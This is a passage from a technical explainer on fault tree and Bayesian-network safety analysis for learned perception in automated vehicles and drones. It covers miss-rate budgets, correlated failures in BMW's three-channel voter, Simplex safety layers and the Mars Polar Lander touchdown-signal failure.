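| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

A miss rate of about 0.124 would use up the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which uses a quarter of the budget. A network that misses one image in ten can still serve a safety function because the vote over twelve images compensates for individual misses.

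The choice of rule matters as much as the quality of the network. By the same formula, a rule requiring five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.17, and a rule requiring seven only about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, a combination that misses about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the budget. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for the network's false detections to set off an alert. Pai leaves false detections to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

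Testers can only estimate the miss rate, so Pai also calculates how many images they need. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that a rate measured on η independent samples differs from the true rate by more than ε. That probability is at most δ = 2e^(−2ηε²), which gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.012, which is half the distance between the required rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. This gives 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 samples. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples.

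A camera that takes ten images a second records that many in 44 minutes. But the formula requires independent samples, and successive images of the same sign are nearly identical.

### When the same glare is in all twelve images

The vote also relies on errors being independent across images. The twelve images cover little more than a second, so whatever hides the sign in the first is likely to hide it in the rest. If all twelve always gave the same answer, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would still miss one sign in ten after the vote, which is 500 times the budget.

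A much weaker dependence is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that on 1 taxi operation in 1,000 glare hides the sign in every image, and that on the other 999 the network misses images independently at a rate of 0.1. The probability of missing the sign is then

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00105

which is about five times the budget. The average miss rate per image is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009

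It has risen by less than 1%, and a test with a tolerance of 0.012 cannot detect the difference.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the independence condition is not met. He argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. Whoever verifies the component must use realistic, correlated images and check all ten requirements, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A test on enough whole approaches to a sign would expose the glare, so his defence holds if someone runs that test.

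Pai also argues that any component that meets the requirements meets the budget, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. This does not hold for the per-image requirement alone. If the network's miss rate without glare were 0.099 instead of 0.1, its average miss rate would be 0.0999. The network would meet the per-image requirement, but the component would still miss five times as many signs as the budget allows.

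To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, a test on whole approaches requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. If images within an approach were independent, 2,200 approaches would have been enough to supply the 26,393 samples.

The number of images in a data set can therefore give a false impression of how much evidence it contains. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built and tested in a simulator, and which should not be used in a real car. They used 27,843 images to choose the network's settings, slightly more than Pai's figure. Judging by the size of the whole data set, these images come from roughly 370 simulated scenes, with only three pedestrian figures. They kept all images from one scene together when they divided the data, because near-identical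 images in training and validation would have made the network look better than it is.

### Runs of misses as events

One way to deal with correlated images is to change the basic event. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adapts fault trees so that the events are patterns of error over time. Missing an obstacle in a single image does no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long run of misses can leave it too little distance to stop. A suitable event might be the obstacle going undetected for more than a certain total time during the approach, whether in one stretch or several.

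Czarnecki and Kuwajima find these patterns by working backwards from unsafe behaviour of the whole car, such as an interruption in braking. They use a model of the car and road to derive which sequences of errors in each component could cause that behaviour. This gives a maximum acceptable rate for each pattern, which testers can compare with recorded sequences. *The missing link* (2021) similarly pairs each pattern of misperceptions with the driving situation in which it leads to a crash. In its example, the car begins a turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close.

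In Pai's tree, the analyst could place the event "glare hides the sign throughout the approach" beside the vote, under an OR gate. This event would have its own probability of 10⁻³ and form a minimal cut set with one member. The vote could then cover only the misses that are independent.

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, has one requirement on sequences. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image. If misses were independent, a network with a 7% miss rate, the most that SMIRK allows within 50 m, would meet this condition in only about 96% of sequences. Reaching 99% would take a miss rate of about 3%. But the requirement places no limit on the other 1% of sequences, so a pedestrian could remain undetected in all five images, and in the next five.

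Software that runs after the network can also turn a brief error into a lasting one. SMIRK has a second network, which rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Once it has rejected an object, the object stays rejected whatever later images show. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that each of their scenes contains only one object. But if the second network wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once, the car will not brake for that pedestrian. Without the rule, the next image, a tenth of a second later, could correct the mistake. Pai's decision software, by contrast, tolerates six missed images.

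### Labels, coverage and pre-processing

A measured miss rate quantifies a basic event but doesn't explain why the misses happen. An analyst who stops there overlooks the underlying causes, like one who stops at "planner fails" and never reaches the airspace database. The network's behaviour comes from its training, so the next causes to look for are in the training data.

Borg and colleagues document this path for SMIRK. The top-level requirement is that the car shall brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this follows a requirement on the learned component, which must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. Then come numerical targets, such as an accuracy of 93% within 80 m, and finally requirements on the data. This is a breakdown of requirements rather than a fault tree, but negating the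 data requirements gives candidate basic events:

| Quality of the data | Requirement for SMIRK | Event after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images match the position of the car's own sensors | Training images come from a camera mounted at another height |
| Complete | Images include partly hidden pedestrians | Training images show every pedestrian in full |
| Balanced | Data represent ages and genders fairly | Training images contain hardly any children |
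| Accurate | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large | Boxes are far too large, so the network misjudges positions |

These events have no sensible probability per trip, because a lack of children in the training set, like the zone dropped by the map converter, affects the whole fleet from the first day. Whether a child steps into the road does vary from trip to trip. The analyst can therefore enter the data gap as a standing condition, like Waymo's confirmation rule, and combine it under an AND gate with an encounter that exposes it.

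SMIRK's data covers only the pedestrian figures in the simulator's catalogue, a graphics library with no evident connection to braking. The catalogue has no girls and no female road workers, so Borg and colleagues could not test whether the network recognises them. They trained the network on three adult figures and kept the only child, a boy, for the final test. This makes the test more demanding, because the network has to recognise a figure unlike those it learned from.

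Labels create a less visible path, because developers use them for both training and testing. Suppose the labelling instructions exclude anyone sitting on the kerb. The network learns not to report seated people, and a test labelled under the same instructions counts each miss as correct. The learned error and the test's failure to reveal it belong under an AND gate, but the labelling instruction appears in both branches, so the gate reduces to that instruction alone, as with the stale database.

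SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, which records exactly which pixels belong to a pedestrian. A script then converts these pixel records into bounding boxes for the network. If the same script also prepares the test images, a mistake in it could have the same effect as the bad instruction.

Pre-processing converts live images to the same form as the training images. Pai assumes that this step does no harm and plans to relax the assumption in later work. SMIRK needs little pre-processing because its simulator produces all images in one format. On a real vehicle, an update to the camera's software might change the contrast or crop the edge of the picture, which would raise the miss rate across all images even though the network had not changed. A fault tree that shows the learned component as a single box has no branch for this failure.

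### Failure rates that depend on the situation

The glare calculation separated one rare condition from all the others. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do the same for the whole operational design domain. They divide it into situations by weather and time of day and keep a separate failure probability for each one, together with a measure of how uncertain it is. They tried this on YOLOv12, an object detection network, with images from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving scenes. The results for people include the following:

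| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

Each person in a single image counts as one trial, so the overall rate does not mean that a car would overlook a third of the people it approaches. Comparing situations is more informative. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detection rate falls to 0.25, but fewer than one in a thousand people in the data appear in that situation, so the overall rate hardly changes. The glare had just as little effect on the average miss rate.

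Twenty-two people are not much evidence, and several may come from the same image. Herd and colleagues allow for scarce data by combining the counts with a prior assumption, so the table gives 0.250 instead of 5/22, or 0.227. A pessimistic prior gives 0.217 and an optimistic one 0.283. They conclude that engineers should either keep the system out of such fog or collect more data there first. The method also depends on assigning each observation to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog became too high. Even a small share of wrong entries had a visible effect because there was so little real fog data to outweigh them.

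An analyst can use these rates in a fault tree by putting the missed detection under an INHIBIT gate with the situation as its condition. The probability of a miss is then the sum, over all situations, of each situation's probability times its miss rate. Excluding fog from the operational design domain removes the fog term only if the car reliably stops operating when fog arrives, so the analyst must add a new event for the car's failure to do so.

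In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) take the conditions from the tree itself. For a self-parking car, they trace a collision with a pedestrian down to failed detection, and from there to light, fog, rain and the angle of the sun. They give each condition measurable limits, such as visibility below 60 m for the densest class of fog. The conditions feed a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Software in the car updates the network from current observations, so the estimate of the detector's reliability changes with the weather.

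They also refined some of the limits automatically from simulation runs, and the rules they published contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun angle, a car travelling at 60 km/h in little rain is outside the operational design domain under one rule and inside it under another. An engineer would have to resolve the contradiction before software could rely on the rules.

Entering weather and traffic as basic events creates a further problem, because these conditions tend to occur together. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree for a perception system with a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. The fault tree has to treat an object's size as independent of whether the object is hidden. In the paper's invented but realistic data, 15% of small objects are mostly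 hidden in average traffic, compared with only 1% of large ones. A sensor that has difficulty with both small and hidden objects therefore faces the two problems together more often than the tree predicts.

Situation-dependent rates can also lead engineers to the wrong remedy. In another example with invented figures, Gansch and colleagues consider a camera that misses 5.5% of objects. It performs better on bright images because they are mostly from sunny days, when detection is easier, but high brightness in itself makes detection slightly worse. Brightening every image before the network received it raised the miss rate to 5.66%, whereas shifting images towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%. An analyst who enters "image too dark" as a basic event because dark images have more misses could therefore prompt engineers to make the detector worse.

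## What happens to the result when failures share a cause?

If a detector misses too many pedestrians, engineers can add a second one that works differently. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 should together miss only one in a million, provided that nothing makes both miss the same pedestrian. The algebra reveals a shared cause if it appears in both branches of the tree, as the drone's airspace database does. But heavy rain often has no box in either branch, so the analyst multiplies the two miss rates even though rain can make both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

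BMW faced this problem with its Personal Pilot L3, which drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework BMW used to develop the system and gain approval for it in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They chose their examples to explain the method rather than to give realistic numbers, so the figures below don't measure how safe the BMW system is.

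### One requirement and three sensor channels

One hazard in the framework is a partially blocked lane. The automated car follows another vehicle through a traffic jam, and that vehicle steers around a third, which has stopped between two lanes. If the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, it hits the stopped vehicle. The top-level safety requirement is that the system shall avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle.

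To find out how reliable the system has to be, Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

fatal crashes per hour = encounters per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision if no reaction) × P(death if collision)

In the example, the car meets such a vehicle once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. A car that doesn't react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The example allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour, a tenth of the rate assumed for human drivers in all scenarios together. The permitted probability of no reaction is therefore

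10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million encounters. Proving this by testing the whole car would take about two million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that means 100 million hours of driving.

The design therefore has three channels, one each for radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner). Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if an object comes too close. The car brakes if at least two channels request it, so it fails to brake if at least two do not detect the vehicle. A fault tree represents this failure condition as a 2-out-of-3 gate.

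Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise between the risk of missing a vehicle and the risk of braking for a false detection. If one request were enough to brake, all three channels would have to miss a vehicle before the car hit it, but any single false detection could cause an emergency stop on the motorway. When two requests are required, one channel's miss or false detection isn't enough to determine whether the car brakes.

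Redundancy does not lower the integrity level of the channels here. ISO 26262 lets engineers build an ASIL D function from two ASIL B elements if these are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement by itself. The requirement here is ASIL B, and a channel that occasionally misses a vehicle doesn't meet it alone, so each channel stays at ASIL B. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard, since voting also stops a software error in one channel from affecting the car's reaction.

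### The voter calculation

Werling and colleagues first illustrate the voting with pedestrians. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Dividing misses by trials would give the first sensor a miss rate of zero, which is too optimistic. They instead estimate the rate from k misses in n trials as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula follows from treating all miss rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. It gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

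p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system. Testing the sensors separately takes 1,000, hence the claimed hundredfold reduction in testing.

The framework later uses the same counts for the partially blocking vehicle, with 1,000 staged encounters on a test track. The three estimates appear as about 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, which looks like a misprint because 1/1002 is about 10⁻³. The printed values would give a voter failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the corrected values give 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit even if the channels are independent. Werling and colleagues draw no conclusion from the printed values and go on to a more detailed simulation.

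If the channels fail independently, the target is still achievable. Each channel would need a miss rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and demonstrating that rate would take about 2,450 encounters without a miss on any channel, far fewer than two million.

But the saving comes from the independence assumption, not from the test data. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 don't show whether the second and third sensors missed the same pedestrian. If they did, the voter failed once in 1,000 encounters. If they didn't, the voter never failed, but the same formula still gives an estimated failure probability of about 10⁻³. Without an assumption about how the misses overlap, the three estimated miss rates are compatible with any voter failure probability from 0 to 0.003.

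### Misses that coincide

Suppose that each channel misses one blocking vehicle in 1,000. If the channels are independent, the voter fails with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that all the misses happen under a single condition that is present in 1% of encounters. To keep the same average, each channel must miss 10% of vehicles under that condition. Even if the channels are independent of each other within the condition, the voter fails with a probability of

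0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

This is more than 90 times the first result, although a test of any single channel would measure the same miss rate as before. Concentrating the misses in fewer encounters makes the voter fail more often:

| Share of encounters with the condition | Miss rate of each channel under it | Probability that the voter fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
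| 10% | 0.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

In the last row, all three channels always fail together, so the voter is no better than a single channel. Tests of the complete system can also easily miss the problem. With a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about three in four test campaigns of 1,000 encounters would contain no voter failure.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. It attributes a fraction β of each unit's failures to a common cause that disables all the units at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. For three channels with two-out-of-three voting, this gives approximately

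P(voter fails) ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

In a fault tree, the first term is an extra basic event, joined to the voting gate by an OR gate. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the result is 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the common cause. Even with β = 0.01, the result is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, four times the independent result. The condition present in 1% of encounters corresponds to a β of about 0.28.

Werling and colleagues mention this model and the binomial failure rate model, in which an occasional shock gives every unit the same chance of failing. The 1% condition is a shock of this kind, with a failure probability of 0.1. They object that engineers would have to estimate the parameters from failures that hardly ever happen. Three misses in 1,000 encounters aren't enough to determine whether β is 0.01 or 0.3. A beta factor also doesn't identify the common cause, so engineers can't use it to decide what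 to change.

### Stationary objects, trucks and rain

In one of the framework's examples of a shared cause, radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, so the two channels may miss it together. The vehicle blocking the lane is stationary, so miss rates from moving traffic would be too low. Werling and colleagues therefore estimate sensor performance separately for each scenario.

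A shared cause can also connect a failure with the severity of its consequences. Trucks can be hard to track because of their length, and collisions with them may injure people differently from collisions with cars. An analyst who multiplies the average miss rate by the average injury risk leaves out this connection. Similarly, a car that loses control of its steering on a slippery road may try to stop in its lane as a back-up, but the same slippery surface makes this less effective by lengthening the braking distance.

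Rain reduces the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h, needs half a second to react, and brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. It stops in 28 m on the dry road and 36 m on the wet one. Its sensors detect the obstacle at 50 m in dry weather and 32 m in rain. An analyst who varies one factor at a time finds no collision, because 32 m is enough on a dry road and 50 m is enough on a wet one. But rain shortens the detection distance and lengthens the stopping distance at the same time, so the car hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

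The example also shows why "the car detects the obstacle too late" is an awkward basic event. The distance that counts as too late depends on the speed and the road surface. A fixed threshold can also overstate the risk, since a car that detects the obstacle slightly late may still slow down enough to prevent serious injury. Werling and colleagues therefore record the detection distance instead of a pass or a fail.

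Engineers can reduce the overlap between channels. In BMW's framework, the channels use different physical principles, and developers train each channel's neural network on a separate data set. They also check the training tools for errors that could affect the car. Separate data sets help less if they are all labelled using the same faulty instruction, such as the one that excluded people sitting on the kerb.

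### From fault trees to Bayesian networks

To calculate with shared causes, Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian network, in which arrows connect variables such as rain and detection distance. The arrows may not form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values:

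f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f(X₁ | parents of X₁) · … · f(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The network represents the condition present in 1% of encounters as one node, with an arrow from it to each channel's miss. It needs seven numbers: the probability of the condition, and a miss rate for each of the three channels with and without it. Describing the same four yes-or-no variables without this structure takes 15 numbers.

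The network can also update its probabilities after an observation. Before an encounter, the radar has a 0.001 probability of missing the vehicle. If the camera has missed the vehicle, the condition must be present, so the radar's probability of missing it rises to 0.1.

A fault tree could also handle this simple case. The analyst would put the condition, as a repeated event, under an AND gate in each channel's branch and get the same 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The better reason to change methods is that fault tree events either happen or don't, whereas speed, rain and detection distance vary by degrees. Werling and colleagues still recommend fault trees early in development, to help estimate how much data a project will need, and for random hardware failures.

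Their network for the blocked lane includes the stopped vehicle's type, angle and position, the car's own speed, the detection distance of each channel and the error in braking. It uses these to calculate the speed of any collision and the risk of injury. They ran 100,000 simulated encounters with values drawn at random from the network and found a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Human drivers in the example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour across all scenarios, so the risk from this scenario alone was more than seven times the total allowed.

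The simulation also showed that the main cause was the car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the vehicle at a shorter distance, and the car needed more room to stop. More accurate braking would have made little difference. Werling and colleagues rejected a lower general speed limit because drivers could then rarely use the system. They also kept a filter that delays the sensors' response, because it prevents false braking.

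Another solution came from the fleet data, which showed that vehicles stopped between lanes mostly when the next lane was congested. The revised design therefore limits how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. The example sets this limit to keep the risk within budget, but gives no new risk figure.

Engineers using a voting gate with three fixed miss rates would not have arrived at this remedy. They might have added a fourth sensor, which would probably also have detected the vehicle later at high speed.

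### The cost in data

The network replaces a very large test of the whole car with many smaller data collections. BMW's existing customer cars supply data on how often each scenario occurs and at what speeds. But these cars carry older sensors, so a development fleet has to measure the new ones. Engineers also have to stage rare scenarios on a test track. The injury model requires accident records.

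Finding out which factors matter requires separate experiments. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on four factors: the stopped vehicle's offset, its angle, the car's speed and rain. In the first experiment, a team changes one factor at a time over 100 trials and finds that offset and speed have an effect but detects none for angle. In the second, a team tests all 16 combinations in 96 trials and finds that angle matters too. The first experiment missed this because it varied the angle only at low speed, where angle has no effect in the equation that generated the data. At high speed, angle has a strong effect.

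Engineers normally drop factors that have little effect. Werling and colleagues advise keeping a weak factor if it influences several channels, because even a small effect may raise the overall risk when it acts on all of them at once.

Each shared condition also splits the data. Of 1,000 random encounters, only about ten would fall under a condition present in 1% of them. If no channel missed a vehicle in those ten, the formula would still give each channel a miss rate of 1/12. The voter's estimated failure probability would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 400 times the target. Staging another 1,000 encounters under that condition, again without a miss, would reduce the condition's contribution to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Engineers can use the network to decide where to collect data, but the hundredfold saving shrinks with every condition they have to test separately.

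Some dependence can remain even then. In the framework's model of one sensor, the known factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If part of that noise comes from an unidentified cause that affects several channels, the calculated risk is still too low.

### A network with assigned failure rates

Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network doesn't by itself account for shared causes. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a fault tree with 29 basic events for collisions involving an autonomous car, then converted it by turning each event into a node and each gate into a table of zeros and ones encoding its logic.

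The tree and the network both gave a collision probability of 0.001 over 10,000 hours. The match shows only that the conversion preserved the tree's logic, although Dai and Kantarci present it as confirmation that the two models are accurate. The conversion also preserved the assumption that the basic events are independent, which remains until someone adds arrows between them. For example, bad weather and a missed object are separate events in the tree, and the conversion rules create no arrow from one to the other.

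Dai and Kantarci assigned failure rates to the basic events at random, not from measurements, so that the total matched a limit of 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. This limit is the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL B, but they applied it to the whole system, including software.

After ten repetitions, Dai and Kantarci reported that perception contributed most to the collision risk, with 46.06 FIT. One passage gives 40.06, but only the higher figure brings the total to 100. The 46.06 FIT is the sum of the rates for eight perception events that can each cause a collision alone. The tree has 18 such events, all with rates between 4.4 and 6.6 FIT. If every rate were equal, perception would account for 8/18, or 44%, of the total. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how many of these events the analysts assigned to perception. Designers can use assigned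 rates as targets, as Dai and Kantarci intend, but can't use them to determine which part of a real car causes the most collisions.

Their tree also puts five sensors under a single AND gate: the camera, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and the unit that measures the car's motion. Under this logic, a car that has lost its camera, lidar and radar is not in danger from sensor failure as long as satellite positioning works. Using their failure rates, the probability that all five fail within 10,000 hours is about 10⁻²¹ if the failures are independent. A beta factor of 1% would raise it to about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

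The master's thesis *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) extends this work and acknowledges that networks become harder to compute and need more detailed parameters as the number of dependencies grows. A second case study, on failures to detect objects, reports the posterior probability of two conditions given that detection has failed: 45.76% for bad weather and 58.72% for a hidden object. These figures need to be compared with how often each condition occurs overall. If the weather were bad 45% of the time, the first figure would mean that weather has almost no effect on detection.

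### Faults that spread to a safety layer

The channels in BMW's blocked-lane example could also fail together because of an error in the lane estimate. Each channel needs the lane's position to determine whether a vehicle is in the way, and the system estimates that position from a camera and map data. If all three channels use the same estimate and it places the blocking vehicle in the next lane, they may all ignore the vehicle even though every sensor has detected it. Werling and colleagues leave this error out for simplicity.

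Another of their examples shows roughly how large it is. They derive a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour from 2,000 hours without a lane estimation failure. If each failure lasted ten seconds, the lane estimate would be wrong in about 1.4 encounters per million, nearly three times the target for the whole system.

Lane information creates a similar path in designs that pair a learned driving system with a simpler safety layer. In one such design, Perception Simplex, the safety layer has its own lidar algorithm, which provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the learned layer misses the obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a stop. It uses no information from the learned layer, so faults there can't affect it. But it doesn't know where the lanes are, so it sometimes stops the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

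Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection. It then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes. To analyse the risk, they draw the software functions as a graph in which a fault can spread along each arrow with a certain probability:

- f₁ is the probability that a lane detection fault leads directly to an unsafe driving plan.
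- f₂ is the probability that an obstacle detection fault does so if nothing stops it.
- f₃ is the probability that a lane detection fault spreads to the safety layer.

If only obstacle detection is faulty, the safety layer prevents an unsafe plan with or without lane data. Bansal and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives. The designs differ when both functions are faulty, as the following table shows for invented values of f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5:

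| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.55 |
| Safety layer without lane data | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Safety layer with lane data | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.325 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. With these values, however, the risk more than triples. The added risk is marginal only if f₂f₃ is small compared with f₁.

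They also prove that the safety layer must not use the output of any function upstream of the obstacle detector, such as a step that prepares the sensor data. A fault in that step could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer, like the stale database behind the drone's two barriers, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Lane detection is admissible under their definition because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. But the definition doesn't rule out failures with a common cause. The two functions receive the same sensor inputs, and in the tests a single driving model, TransFuser++, produced both outputs. If each function is wrong in one scene in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one scene in a million. If a tenth of each function's errors come from something that makes both wrong, such as a dirty camera, both are wrong in about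 one scene in 10,000. The proof still holds, because it covers only cases in which lane detection works, but those cases may be less typical than the graph suggests.

In simulation, the car with only the learned layer hit an undetected obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs, while the cars with a safety layer always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs without lane data and seven of ten with it. All runs used stationary obstacles in clear daylight, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct. The tests therefore measured the benefit of sharing lane data but not the added risk. Measuring that risk would require scenes where the driving model gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong.

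## Which paths to harm does a fault tree leave out?

An analyst who notices a shared cause can add it to the tree, but some other paths are harder to include. The analyst may dismiss an event as unrealistic or stop expanding the tree one level too early, and ordinary gates can't represent a feedback loop or an attacker who picks the weakest point.

An analyst can't tell from the calculated probability whether the fault tree is missing an event. Suppose the known causes under an OR gate add up to a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the analyst has forgotten another cause with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The true probability is then about 100 times the calculated one.

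### The leg signal on Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as planned just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and never heard from it again. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work from designs and tests. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, assessed 33 possible failure modes and judged seven plausible. The board had little doubt that the descent engines shut down too early, although it couldn't rule out the other six. The most likely path has five steps:

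1. At about 1,500 m, the lander's three legs unfold. The jolt makes the magnetic sensor in a leg briefly signal contact with the ground.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds and records a touchdown if two readings in a row are positive.
3. The sensor returns to normal, but the software keeps the record.
4. At 40 m, the software rejects any sensor that is signalling touchdown at that moment. This one isn't, so it passes.
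5. The software now permits engine shutdown, finds a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor, and stops the engines.

The lander, still descending at 13 m/s, then falls the remaining 40 m and hits the surface at about 22 m/s.

The false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, it depends on when the signal starts, and a signal of d milliseconds has a (d − 10)/10 probability of covering two readings. For a 16-millisecond signal, the probability is 0.6. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Each time, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more, long enough to stop the engines.

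A touchdown signal from one leg was enough to shut down the engines, because they had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. This rule made a late shutdown less likely, but it meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could cause an early one.

Drawn as a fault tree, the path looks like this:

```
Engines stop above the surface
└─ AND
   ├─ software holds a false record of touchdown
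   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ J: unfolding jolts a leg sensor for two readings
   │     ├─ B: software reads the sensors before 40 m
   │     └─ K: software keeps the record after the signal ends
   ├─ sensor passes the check at 40 m
   └─ software permits shutdown at 40 m
```

The last two events are normal operation, so under the "no miracles" rule the analyst assumes they happen. That leaves {J, B, K} as the minimal cut set, and none of these three events is a component failure. The sensors were known to give false signals when the legs unfolded. Reading the sensors early was a requirement, intended to keep the processor's workload constant. The software kept the record because nobody had told its designers about the false signals.

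The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data above a set height, first 12 m and later 40 m. But JPL found that engineers had left this requirement out of the software specification, so nobody tested it. The team building the next lander removed K with one line of code that clears the record.

Before launch, the project drew fault trees only for certain mechanisms that had no backup, and none for the whole system. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assigned more than 50 senior experts to assess the coming landing with a fault tree. Their final report is dated two days before the landing. The experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but saw no cause for concern after Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software's design and testing to them.

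The experts' tree therefore contained the right event but lacked the gate below it, with J, B and K as inputs. To draw that gate, the experts would have had to ask how the software could hold a false record, then compare the answer with the code and the leg tests. A test in June 1997 had already shown the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

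A test in June 1998 could also have revealed the flaw. Technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. They corrected the wiring and pressed on the footpads to check it, but didn't unfold the legs again. The flaw was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early and let go, and the simulated engines shut down prematurely.

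### Order and timing

The software team had tested the case of a sensor stuck on. The software rejected that sensor at 40 m and waited for the others, so a permanent false signal was harmless. This result gave the engineers some confidence in the design, but a brief false signal could still destroy the lander. "Sensor falsely signals touchdown" is therefore a poor basic event, because its effect depends on when the signal ends.

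Dynamic fault trees, which Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd introduced in 1992 for fault-tolerant computers, add gates for some cases where the order of events matters. Besides the PRIORITY AND gate, they include a spare gate for a back-up that takes over when the main unit fails, and a functional dependency gate for an event that disables several other parts.

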